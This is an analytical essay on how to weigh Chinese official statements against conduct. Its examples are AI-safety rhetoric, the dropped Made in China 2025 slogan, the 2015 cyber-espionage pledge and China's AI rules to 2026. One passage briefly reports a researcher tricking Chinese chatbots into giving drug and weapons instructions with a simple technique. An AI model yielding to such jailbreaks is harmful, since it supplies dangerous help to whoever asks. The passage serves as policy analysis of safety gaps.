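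Dividing 90 by 70 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which means that the speech is 1.3 times as probable if the tests are coming as it is if they aren't. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 35.5%

The table compares this with two other things the analyst might observe.

| What the analyst observes | Likelihood if tests are coming | Likelihood if not | Ratio | 30% becomes |
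|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's speech on safe AI | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | about 35.5% |
| A draft mandatory standard for the tests | 40% | 8% | 5 | about 68% |
| No such speech, though one was likely | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 12.5% |

The draft standard has a much larger effect than the speech, even though it is less likely in either case, because officials seldom draft a mandatory standard for tests they don't intend to require. As the last row shows, if nearly everyone expected the speech, its absence is more informative than its presence. This is why analysts pay attention when a familiar phrase disappears.

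Most disagreements about Chinese statements are about the 70 per cent figure, the chance that leaders would give the speech even if they were not concerned about AI risk. Someone who thought leaders had fewer other reasons to talk about safety might put it at 45 per cent, and the same speech would then raise the estimate that they are concerned to 46 per cent. Someone who thought leaders would give the speech regardless would put the chance at 90 per cent whether or not they were concerned, and the speech would not change the estimate.

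Ten such speeches may be no more convincing than one, because officials are expected to repeat set phrases. Once the leader has spoken, each further speech may be 95 per cent likely whether the tests are coming or not. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the analyst should stay at 35.5 per cent, the estimate after the first speech. If each speech were independent evidence, ten would multiply the odds by about 12 and raise the estimate from 30 to 84 per cent.

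A repeated statement is informative if the speaker could have stayed silent, or if it now comes from a higher authority. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control, and in October 2023 Xi put the same demand in his Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi's adoption of it gave readers new information, which repetition by yet another vice minister would not have done.

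News reports have the same problem. On 16 September 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate about slowing AI as trying to contain China. Eight days later, Sputnik International's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) repeated the article's summary word for word. A reader who found both might think a Russian outlet had independently confirmed the Chinese report, but both relied on the same reporting.

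### Three overall readings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, takes the most hopeful view. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), updated in October, argues that Beijing has shown since at least 2017 that it is willing to cooperate on international rules for AI. The memo cites Xi's calls for a global framework, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in 2025 against reckless competition between countries, and Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

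The memo's best argument is that the message has stayed much the same over several years and across many speakers. But if officials are repeating one policy, each additional speaker adds less evidence than an independent one would. Nearly all the official statements in the memo also had foreigners in the audience, and the main exception is a TC260 framework.

The way statements are selected can also mislead. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, made a similar collection and said openly that they had looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks. In a country with thousands of AI experts, such a search would find some such statements whether the concern was common or rare. They quote a 2021 paper, co-written by the computer scientist Gao Wen, which warned that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default.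 In December 2026 Gao told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). The two statements are compatible, since Gao still wants rules to make AI trustworthy, but someone who read only the first would get a misleading picture of his views.

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, claimed only that concern was growing among leading scientists and beginning to reach senior policymakers. Sheehan relied little on China's signature of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk by 28 countries and the European Union. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Beijing had its own reason to sign because it feared exclusion from international rule-making. Sheehan thought new powers for testing bodies, or a national AI safety institute, would be stronger evidence.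 The Party called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024, but according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, China then created something closer to a platform for foreign engagement.

If Beijing rejected a binding agreement that it had helped write and that limited China and the US equally, that would be strong evidence against the hopeful reading. It has not yet faced that choice. In September 2026, an analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* called China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. This is some evidence that China is unwilling to slow down, but only weak evidence that it is unwilling to negotiate.

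A pseudonymous commenter on an internet forum was much more sceptical. In the commenter's view, a few passages in Party documents show what the leadership is thinking, and the rest are filler. Some of the filler is performance, which keeps the official story consistent and supplies talking points. The other filler consists of truisms, which officials include so that they can later prove they had thought of a problem. Both kinds also make the important passages hard for outsiders to find. The commenter considered all of the Party's considerable signalling on AI safety to be filler.

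The comment responded to reports of a Party study guide that mentioned AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters, which the commenter took to mean that the Party would not act strongly on any of them. Sheehan drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar list in the Party's July 2024 decision, where AI safety appeared near food safety and biosecurity. Sheehan thought the leadership had in mind large threats to public safety, not the content that chatbots produce. The commenter's inference is weaker, because the Party's COVID-19 controls show that it will act very strongly against a biological danger. The commenter admitted to relying mostly on intuition, could not find the guide itself, and conceded that a reported line about "the fate of all mankind" was some evidence of real concern if Xi meant it.

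This reading explains why safety language can be everywhere while little changes, but it can also be used to explain away any text. To be testable, it has to allow that some text or action would count against it. An order giving a named ministry a budget and a deadline for testing dangerous capabilities would be hard to dismiss as a truism. So would a decision to stop a favoured company from releasing a model for reasons unrelated to political content.

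Others would give statements little weight and judge by conduct. Colville argues that outsiders should measure China's promises against "observable safety failures". In late 2025 Colville tricked chatbots from DeepSeek and Alibaba into giving instructions for making drugs and weapons, using a simple technique that OpenAI had blocked long before. Colville expects "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post by a co-author of a 2025 paper on Chinese AI regulation, predicts that American leaders won't take Chinese speeches seriously while China's leading developers publish so little about safety, but that binding rules would be a "signal of seriousness".

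The post also gives a good reason to count inaction as evidence. A state that can enforce tests for political content could probably also require tests of whether models help with weapons, so China's failure to do so is stronger evidence than the same failure in a country without such a system. Still, regulators may believe that current models are not yet dangerous enough to need such tests, and a badly protected chatbot may show only that one company was careless.

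Judging by conduct also has practical limits. Outsiders can't see secret tests or rules still under discussion, and a government has no conduct to judge on a danger it has not yet faced. Colville relies partly on official texts, namely the State Council's 2017 AI plan and a 2018 speech by Xi, to argue that Beijing puts national standing first. Colville therefore takes official statements about ambition more seriously than those about safety.

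Someone who looked only at conduct would also learn of new policy late. TC260's first framework, published in 2024, gave some warning of the labelling standards that followed, before there was any enforcement to observe. If statements on severe risks also turned out to predict binding rules when company practice gave no sign of them, that would be strong evidence against relying on conduct alone.

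## Made in China 2025, a slogan dropped while the policy continued

An expected phrase may disappear because policy has changed, or because something else has made the phrase awkward to use. One example is the name Made in China 2025, which refers to a ten-year plan to upgrade Chinese industry. Chinese officials and state media used the name constantly for three years, then nearly stopped in mid-2018, as a trade war with the United States was beginning. State support for the industries in the plan kept growing. President Trump nevertheless took the silence as evidence that China had abandoned the plan, according to PBS's *Made in China 2025*.

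### The plan and the objections to it

The State Council issued *Made in China 2025* in May 2015 as a notice to every province and ministry, instructing them to "implement it meticulously". The plan described Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong" and highly dependent on foreign countries for key technology. Its long-term goal was for China to lead the world in manufacturing by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

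The plan covered ten sectors: information technology, including chips; machine tools and robots; aerospace; ships and offshore equipment; railways; energy-saving and new-energy vehicles; electrical equipment; farm machinery; new materials; and medicines and medical devices. Across the economy, China was to supply 70 per cent of its own core components and key materials by 2025.

A technical roadmap followed that autumn. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, count more than 250 targets in it. By 2025 Chinese companies were to hold 80 per cent of the home market for new-energy vehicles, 70 per cent for industrial robots and 10 per cent for large passenger jets. When foreign business groups complained about the roadmap in 2016, officials replied that it was "just a think tank exercise", according to an analyst quoted in *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors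 on Its Own Policies*, a New York Times report reprinted by WRAL. But the roadmap had far more authority than a think-tank paper, because a vice premier led the committee that published it and Ma Kai, then a vice premier, endorsed it in public.

Foreign governments objected that Beijing would reach these targets by subsidising Chinese firms and making foreign firms hand over technology in exchange for market access. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative mentioned the plan 116 times in a report on China's trade practices. Trump then announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, including products linked to the plan. In May American negotiators in Beijing demanded that China stop subsidising the plan's industries, according to ABC, the Australian broadcaster.

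### How the slogan disappeared

For *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, Chen collected 2,542 articles from Xinhua and *People's Daily* that used the name between June 2014 and June 2019. At the peak in late 2015, the two outlets published more than four a day. Coverage nearly stopped on 17 May 2018, and only about 40 articles appeared in the following year.

Within weeks, Martina, Yao and Chen (2018) reported in *Facing U.S. blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message* that Xinhua had used the name more than 140 times in Chinese in the first five months of the year, but not once after 5 June. Three state media journalists told them they had instructions not to use it, while two others had received none. In late June, however, a speech on a high-level agency's website and some local government sites still mentioned the plan.

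Official documents then began to omit the plan. In December 2018 the State Council dropped it from the list of priorities for which it rewards local governments, according to Caixin Global's *‘Made in China 2025’ Dropped From List of Local Government Priorities* (2018). In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang left the name out of the government's annual work report for the first time in three years. The state planning agency also left it out of its own report, though both reports had featured it prominently a year earlier, according to the Macau Daily Times. MERICS's *Evolving Made in China 2025* adds that the term "self sufficiency rate" largely vanished from policy papers.

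An analyst comparing set phrases would have had good reason to think the policy had changed. The slogan disappeared suddenly from several of the government's most authoritative texts and did not return.

### What happened to the money and the rules

The state's main investment fund for semiconductors, often called the Big Fund, raised more money each time. Fortune (2024) gives the amounts.

| Round | Capital raised | Status of the slogan |
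|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | Not yet launched |
| 2019 | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | Missing from the premier's report |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Still out of official use |

These figures don't measure how well the fund used the money it raised, and corruption scandals followed some of the earlier investments. But the second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, so it is very unlikely that the government was giving up on making its own chips.

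Other support also grew, though unevenly. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that tax breaks for innovation nearly tripled between 2018 and 2022, rising by an average of 28.8 per cent a year. Investment through government guidance funds, which combine public and private money to back favoured industries, increased more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. *Beijing vows to upgrade country's manufacturing in 'two sessions' conference* (Meng, 2019) reported that the 2019 budget accompanying Li's report raised science and technology spending by 13.4 per cent, to 354.3 billion yuan.

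Direct grants are the main exception. The average grant to a listed company rose by 80 per cent between 2015 and 2023, slightly less than the economy grew, and companies outside the plan's sectors gained at least as much as those inside. Grants therefore don't show that the state concentrated its money on the plan.

China tightened its procurement rules after it dropped the slogan. A 2021 government document known as Document 551 called on public hospitals to buy certain equipment, such as CT scanners, from producers in China. Imports of CT equipment fell by 45 per cent over the next two years. Foreign companies still had about 80 per cent of the market in 2022 because many of them had moved production to China.

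*China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (Reuters, December 2025) described a requirement that at least half of the equipment chipmakers install when they add capacity be Chinese. According to The Decoder, officials usually reject applications that fall short but make exceptions for advanced production lines. The government has not published the rule, so someone who read only official texts would have missed it.

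Leaders pursued the same aims under other names. On 28 May 2018, eleven days after the coverage stopped, Xi said in a speech that core technology "cannot be demanded, bought or begged". Li's 2019 report promised to make China strong in manufacturing and to expand "Intelligent Plus" initiatives, a phrase that Asia Times (2019) interpreted as Made in China 2025. Later slogans included "dual circulation" and "new quality productive forces". Chen found that state media used "core technology" more often on average after mid-2018, and "indigenous innovation" about as often as before.

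The advisory committee also kept updating the roadmap, with new editions in 2019 and 2023. The 2023 title refers to "China's manufacturing industry" where the original had "Made in China 2025", so a search for the old name could easily have missed that edition.

### How many targets China met

Assessments of the results differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reviewed more than 260 targets and reported that China had met 86 per cent of them. Blaugher and colleagues, who work for a commission that advises the US Congress, chose the main targets in each sector and compared them with recent market data. They concluded that China had broadly met its goals in only about half the sectors.

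Boullenois and colleagues looked beyond the official targets. They asked whether China had become less dependent on imports and on foreign companies, and whether its own companies had become globally competitive and technologically advanced. Their firm, Rhodium Group, rated only railways and electrical equipment as strong on all four measures. The two studies differ sharply in places.

| Sector | Blaugher and colleagues, on the main targets | Boullenois and colleagues, on reducing dependence on imports and foreign firms |
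|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | Mostly met | Strong |
| Energy-saving and new-energy vehicles | Mostly met | Mixed |
| Medicines and medical devices | Mostly met | Weak |
| Farm machinery | Mostly missed | Strong |

The two studies differ on farm machinery, though both estimate that China met about 90 per cent of its own demand in 2023, against a target of 95 per cent for 2025. Boullenois and colleagues counted the target as achieved, but Blaugher and colleagues did not, and gave more weight to high-powered machines, where foreign brands have about 80 per cent of the market. China had already met 90 per cent of its overall demand in 2016, so the plan deserves little credit for the 2023 figure.

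On medicines, Blaugher and colleagues counted seven new drugs from China that American regulators had approved since 2019, which met the goal of winning foreign approval for five to ten. Boullenois and colleagues were more concerned with how many medicines China still imports.

Sources disagree even about the target for chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts it at 70 per cent domestic supply by 2025. Boullenois and colleagues say there was no explicit target, and Blaugher and colleagues use a projection in the roadmap of 50 per cent by 2020. China made 16.6 per cent of its own chips in 2020, far short of that projection, even though this was the industry where the state was spending most visibly. The plan was therefore a better guide to spending than to results.

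### What the silence revealed

By May 2018 Beijing had a strong reason to stop using the name whether or not it meant to keep the policy. Its silence was therefore about equally likely in either case and should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of future spending.

Dropping the slogan did reveal something about diplomacy. A Western diplomat told Martina and colleagues at the time that the Chinese "won't stop doing it" but were changing how they talked about it. Of the 40 or so articles that still used the name in the following year, five were about relations with Europe, including one on a meeting between Xi and President Macron of France. The name began to reappear in May 2019, after trade talks with Washington broke down. Chen calls the silence a "concession in perception", which fits this pattern well, although nobody outside the leadership knows exactly why the order came when it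 did.

The original 2015 text of Made in China 2025 was much more informative than the later decision to drop the slogan. The State Council had told named bodies to act, and by the end of 2018 they had produced 445 national policy documents to carry out the plan. The plan also influenced the 2017 AI plan. Someone who took the 2015 text literally would have correctly expected more state money for chips and electric vehicles, and more pressure on buyers to choose Chinese products.

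An analyst who projected the existing trend would have got much of the forecast right without the plan. Beijing had been expanding its industrial programmes since 2006, and the first round of the chip fund came a year before the plan. The plan added detail about which industries would benefit, but the figures on grants show that this detail was only partly reliable.

### Whether some targets really were softened

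When officials stopped mentioning the plan, they may also have scaled back parts of it. In December 2018 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering delaying some targets, according to the Macau Daily Times' *China’s made in 2025 ambitions are a paper tiger* (2018). Some opposition inside China was genuine. Lou Jiwei, finance minister from 2013 to 2016, told reporters in March 2019, "I was against it from the start", according to VOA (2019). Other delegates said the government was making adjustments.

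The revised list for local governments is harder to dismiss as public relations because it affected rewards. South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on ‘Made in China’* explains that under the 2016 version, Beijing set up a special fund for the plan and told local governments to support related projects. But the newspaper concluded that the new list dropped the plan "in name only", and the State Council had added industrial transformation as a priority. In its 2019 budget report, the finance ministry also promised to use government funds to promote high-quality manufacturing.

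Support did weaken in some industries. Subsidies for machine tools began to disappear as local governments turned to robots, and some toolmakers went bankrupt. Energy-saving vehicles, a category that includes efficient petrol cars, also lost priority. The State Council's vehicle plan for 2012 to 2020 covered both energy-saving and new-energy vehicles, but its successor was for new-energy vehicles alone and mentioned energy-saving ones only briefly. Here the dropped phrase did indicate a change of policy, since Washington had not made an issue of it and it disappeared from the document that set the industry's priorities.

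The main slogan covered all ten sectors, so analysts could not tell from its disappearance which industries would lose support. They had to look at subsidies and the plans for each industry.

### Applying this to AI

When official statements omit or drop a phrase about AI risk, analysts should check budgets and implementing documents before concluding that the policy has changed. If Chinese leaders stopped mentioning loss of control, for example, an analyst should find out whether the state was still funding laboratories that test for it, whether TC260 was still drafting standards on it, and whether the CAC had changed its conditions for releasing models. If that work continued, the leaders probably had a diplomatic or domestic reason to avoid the phrase. If the funding ended and the drafts lapsed as well, they had probably changed the policy.

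A published goal on AI safety may not predict action as well as this industrial plan did. Made in China 2025 offered companies and local officials money they wanted. Strict rules on dangerous AI capabilities would burden many of the same people, who would have reason to delay them.

Checking is also harder than in 2018. Boullenois and colleagues point out that Beijing did not publish its science and technology plan for 2020 to 2035, although it had published earlier plans. The public learned of the equipment rule for chipmakers only through the press. An analyst who finds no budget or order behind a statement on AI should therefore be slower than before to conclude that none exists.

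## The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber espionage

The US Trade Representative (USTR) report that attacked Made in China 2025 in March 2018 also accused China of hacking American companies for their trade secrets. Xi had promised President Obama in September 2015 that the Chinese government would not do this. The promise came from China's top leader and concerned conduct that spies try to hide. Chinese hacking of foreign companies fell sharply in those years, but the decline began more than a year before the promise.

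### What Xi promised

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The pledge covered only commercial espionage, so it left both countries free to hack each other for military and diplomatic secrets. It also did not cover hackers who acted without their government's knowledge. Obama told reporters that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China, and Obama called this reasonable.

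The two governments set up no inspections or penalties. They agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year, mainly to review how quickly each side answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. The Chinese participants were to include the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and the CAC, listed under an earlier English name. The list did not mention the army, although the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking the year before.

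*Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same pledge in almost identical English, so the two sides had at least agreed on a text. Another item covers theft of business secrets by any means, not just by computer, but it only affirms that states "should not" do this, which is weaker than a promise to stop.

Xi's spoken version differed again. In the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), the interpreter has Xi promising that neither government will engage in online theft of intellectual property, without mentioning commercial purpose. Taken literally, that promise would forbid more than the written pledge. The written text is the better guide because officials on both sides had checked it.

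Beijing did not admit any wrongdoing by agreeing to the pledge. It had always denied stealing commercial secrets, and Xi said at the same press conference that China "strongly opposes and combats" such theft.

### The threat of sanctions

Obama had spent more than a year increasing the pressure on China to agree. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged the five army officers, the first time it had brought such charges against employees of a foreign state. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking. Newspapers then reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Nine days before the summit, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

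Even so, the pledge went further than some people expected. Fortune (2015) had predicted a few days earlier that the two leaders would reach an agreement on cyber warfare that left out commercial theft.

The surprise is good evidence that the pressure changed what Xi was willing to say. It is weaker evidence of what he meant to do, because a leader who planned to let the hacking continue would also have had reason to sign, to avoid sanctions during a state visit. Obama seems to have recognized this. He told reporters, "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" and said the United States would keep sanctions available for past and future hacking. That threat made the promise more credible, since Washington could punish Chinese companies if it caught Beijing breaking it.

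### What FireEye counted

The main measurement is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed the activity between early 2013 and mid-2016 of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely. It found 262 compromises, of which 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries.

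FireEye learned of these intrusions by investigating breaches for clients, monitoring their networks and collecting data from its security products. To work out who was responsible, its analysts compared the hackers' tools, the language settings in their software, their working hours, the servers they used and the information they were after. Hackers can fake any one of these clues, so the analysts looked for several that agreed. FireEye was fairly confident that the groups served Chinese interests, but much less sure how far the government directed each one. Some were military units, while others were contractors, criminals or "patriotic hackers". The government's role matters because the pledge covered only hacking that a government carried out or knowingly supported.

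FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye also found 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, compared with the 60 to 70 or so Chinese groups it had tracked in 2013.

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014. It saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment. It concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

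The figures warrant caution. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, although a large part, with 3,100 customers in 67 countries according to Weedon's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2015). The blog emptywheel complained that FireEye did not show where the decline had occurred, and pointed out that the numbers might rise later as companies discovered break-ins that had begun months or years earlier.

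By June 2016, victims had had two years to notice an intrusion from mid-2014 but only a few weeks to notice one from May 2016. The start of the decline is therefore fairly reliable, but the very low figures after the pledge are probably undercounts. FireEye's count also combined commercial theft with ordinary spying, which Xi's pledge did not cover.

FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to invent a decline. It had more reason to exaggerate the importance of one cause it proposed, the publicity its own reports had given to Chinese hacking.

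### Why the hacking fell

Commercial hacking began to decline before September 2015, so the pledge alone cannot have caused the change. Beijing may have decided to cut back in 2014, and Xi may have announced an existing policy in 2015. The timing is consistent with this, because the decline began soon after the Justice Department charged the five officers. On this account, the pledge was sincere, but American pressure had already caused much of the decline before Xi made it.

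Some of what FireEye saw after the summit also suggests restraint. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies in the semiconductor industry, but FireEye saw no sign that they took any data. Another group had packaged files on navigation projects at an American software company in 2014, apparently to steal them. It returned in early 2016 and looked at files on the same project, but did not take any.

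Other cases look worse for China. Between August 2015 and March 2016, a hacking group inside an American technology company's network put data on navigation software into compressed files, probably to take it out. Several groups installed back doors that would let them return later, so a group that had taken nothing may not have finished.

The second explanation is that Xi was reorganising the armed forces. He took charge of a new leadership group on internet security in February 2014, and wanted fewer military units running separate hacking operations. The main change, which gathered the army's cyber forces into a new branch, came on 31 December 2015. This may help explain the low activity in 2016, but it came too late to have started the decline. A reorganisation should also have changed the behaviour of many groups at about the same time, and FireEye found no coordinated shift.

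Xi's campaign against corruption began early enough that it could have contributed to the decline in hacking. It targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes, possibly including army hackers who stole secrets for private clients. FireEye thought the campaign had contributed but gave no example of anyone punished for this kind of hacking. If the campaign was the main cause, the hacking that remained would have been more firmly under state control than before, which Washington did not want.

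Chinese hackers may also have become harder to catch. One group developed new tools in late 2014 after a published report exposed one of its main ones, and it designed some of the replacements to avoid detection. In 2016, FireEye described the threat as smaller but "more focused". However, another group used the same tools and servers from mid-2014 to June 2016 to break into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States. Better concealment can therefore explain only part of the decline.

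These causes could all have operated at once, and the overall decline can't show how much each contributed. It would have helped to compare the hacking that the pledge forbade with the hacking it permitted. A reorganisation or better concealment should have reduced the visible theft of both trade secrets and military secrets. If only trade-secret theft had fallen after September 2015, the pledge would have been the most likely reason.

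FireEye published no such comparison. It did report that Chinese groups were still sending deceptive emails to government bodies in Taiwan, Vietnam and Mongolia after the summit, which fits the idea that Beijing was keeping to the distinction. But it gave no earlier figures for these attacks, so they may have fallen too. Many thefts would also have been hard to classify. Navigation technology, for example, is useful to both an airline supplier and an air force, and FireEye said it often could not tell the purpose of a theft without knowing who used the data.

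### Whether China broke the promise

At first, China appeared to be keeping its word. Private security executives and government advisers thought so in June 2016, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). American officials were more cautious. One told reporters that the government was "still doing an assessment" but that the latest round of talks had gone well, NDTV reported.

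By 2018 the American position had hardened. Inside Cybersecurity quotes USTR's finding that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain trade secrets. The State Department cited this finding but still said only that it was "closely monitoring" whether China kept its commitments.

That October, the Justice Department charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with stealing jet engine technology, but the hacking it described ended in May 2015, so it could not have broken the pledge. A second case, in December, was more damaging because it covered a campaign that had continued into 2018. Prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security. The hackers had broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, which gave them a way into those companies too. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said that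 this violated China's commitment.

In May 2024 USTR found that China had "even become more aggressive" in its efforts to acquire foreign technology, particularly through hacking. The finding came from a review of the tariffs USTR had imposed after the 2018 investigation, so USTR had some interest in showing that the problem continued. The same review credited the tariffs with persuading China to take steps towards ending some of its practices.

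China probably broke the promise by 2018 at the latest. The best evidence is the December indictment, which links specific break-ins after the pledge to a Chinese ministry, although it remains an accusation. It also suggests that some hacking continued unnoticed while FireEye's figures were falling. Xi's pledge was a fairly good guide to China's behavior in 2016 but a poor one by 2018.

### What a promise about AI would need

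American and Chinese leaders have since reached understandings about AI, and they may one day promise to limit how companies train the most capable models, or to have those models tested for severe dangers. The 2015 case suggests that outsiders would need three things to judge such a promise, and AI lacks much of what made even a partial judgement possible in that case.

One factor is pressure, both before and after a promise is made. In 2015 the United States could threaten specific companies that had gained from stolen secrets. It also gave up nothing in return, since Obama said the American government did not steal commercial secrets anyway. A limit on AI training would restrict American companies too, so Beijing could reasonably ask for proof that they were obeying it. Washington could threaten tighter controls on chips or offer to relax them, but it already restricts chip sales for other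 reasons, and China may doubt that keeping a promise about AI would change those restrictions. Pressure to test models might be easier to apply, because foreign governments and customers could refuse to use models whose developers had not published their test results.

Both sides would also need to mean the same thing by what they signed. They did so on paper in 2015, but whether a given theft broke the pledge depended on the thief's intent. A numerical limit on training, such as a cap on the total computation in a run, could avoid that problem, though developers might find ways to build dangerous models below the cap. A promise to test models for "safety" would be much vaguer. China could truthfully say that it already requires *anquan* tests, even if most of them check for forbidden political content. An agreement on testing would have to name the dangers, such as help with making biological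 weapons, and state which test results should stop a release.

Counting would be the hardest part. The victims of Chinese hacking were mostly outside China, so FireEye could examine their networks without Beijing's permission. Training happens in a company's own data centres, and there is no foreign victim whose network an investigator could examine. Without inspections or reliable records of where chips are and how developers use them, outsiders would have to rely on leaks, intelligence and the companies' own reports. Testing is somewhat easier to check. Anyone can download an open-weight model and see whether it helps with dangerous requests, but they cannot tell from this what the developer tested before release or which models it has kept private.

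The counting would also have to begin before the promise. FireEye's records went back to early 2013, and without them nearly everyone would have credited the pledge with a decline that had started in 2014. A government that wants to know whether a future promise on AI has worked should therefore find out now how often Chinese developers test their models for severe dangers, and how often the results lead them to delay a release.

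## Promised AI safety rules and what was issued from 2017 to 2026

Beijing first set deadlines for AI safety rules in 2017, so some of its promises can now be checked. Whether it kept them depends partly on the kind of document that followed. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal ministry rules can create penalties, so frameworks, guidelines and policy opinions can't, however powerful the body that issues them. Companies must also follow mandatory national standards, but they can legally ignore recommended ones unless a regulator makes compliance a condition of something they need, such as permission to launch a chatbot.

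### The deadlines in the 2017 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) aimed to make China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030 and set three deadlines for AI rules.

| Due | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethics norms, policies and regulations in some areas | Met |
| 2025 | A first system of laws, regulations and ethics norms, and the ability to assess and control AI safety | Partly met |
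| 2030 | A more complete system of laws, regulations and ethics norms | Not yet due |

The 2020 target was easy to meet because it required only a start in some areas. In 2019 an expert committee under the science ministry published eight non-binding principles for AI governance. From January 2020, binding rules required online services to label audio and video they had faked with AI.

By the end of 2025, China had ethics norms and several binding regulations on AI, but no general AI law. It had also built a system for testing chatbots before their public release, though most of the tests concern forbidden content. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre of the CAC, as saying in September 2026 that China still urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data,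 back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Wang's centre might do some of that work, so it has an interest in calling for more. Even so, his admission of a gap nine months after the deadline is more believable than a claim that the target had been met.

### The AI law

In 2023 the State Council announced in its yearly legislative plan that it was preparing a draft AI law to submit to the national legislature. It repeated this in the 2024 plan. In May 2025 it dropped the draft law from the plan and included only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". The Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI concluded in *AI Safety in China #21* that a law was still on the agenda but no longer urgent.

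The AI law has probably lost priority, since it dropped out of the government's drafting schedule. Its omission is better evidence of a change in policy than the silence about Made in China 2025, because Washington had not campaigned against the law.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the unofficial drafts of an AI law, disagreed. Writing in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, Zhang argued that the government still planned to pass a comprehensive law, but would first add AI clauses to other laws, such as the one on road traffic, and issue small, targeted regulations. Having spent years drafting a comprehensive law, Zhang has reason to hope for one, but the government did add an AI clause to an existing law that October.

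The legislature added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law in the first revision since the law took effect in 2017. The article commits the state to support AI research, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It has the highest legal rank of any text on AI safety that China has issued so far but, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out, it belongs to a chapter on what the state will promote and creates no new duties for developers.

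Scholars have gone much further than the government. A group that included Zhang published a full draft law in March 2024, translated in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, a later version added whistleblower protections and required ethics reviews in more cases. Early in 2026, a rival group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined the fourth version of its own "model law", which would require developers of foundation models (the large models on which other products are built) to monitor and assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

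Zhou Hui, who leads the second group, has also proposed giving the State Council legal power to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. But Zhou conceded that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports. The drafts have no official standing. They show what well-placed experts can propose in public, and they would give officials a starting text if the leadership decided to legislate.

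Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that scholars were still producing drafts in October 2026. Two months earlier, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, had told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites this as one sign that Beijing takes the danger seriously.

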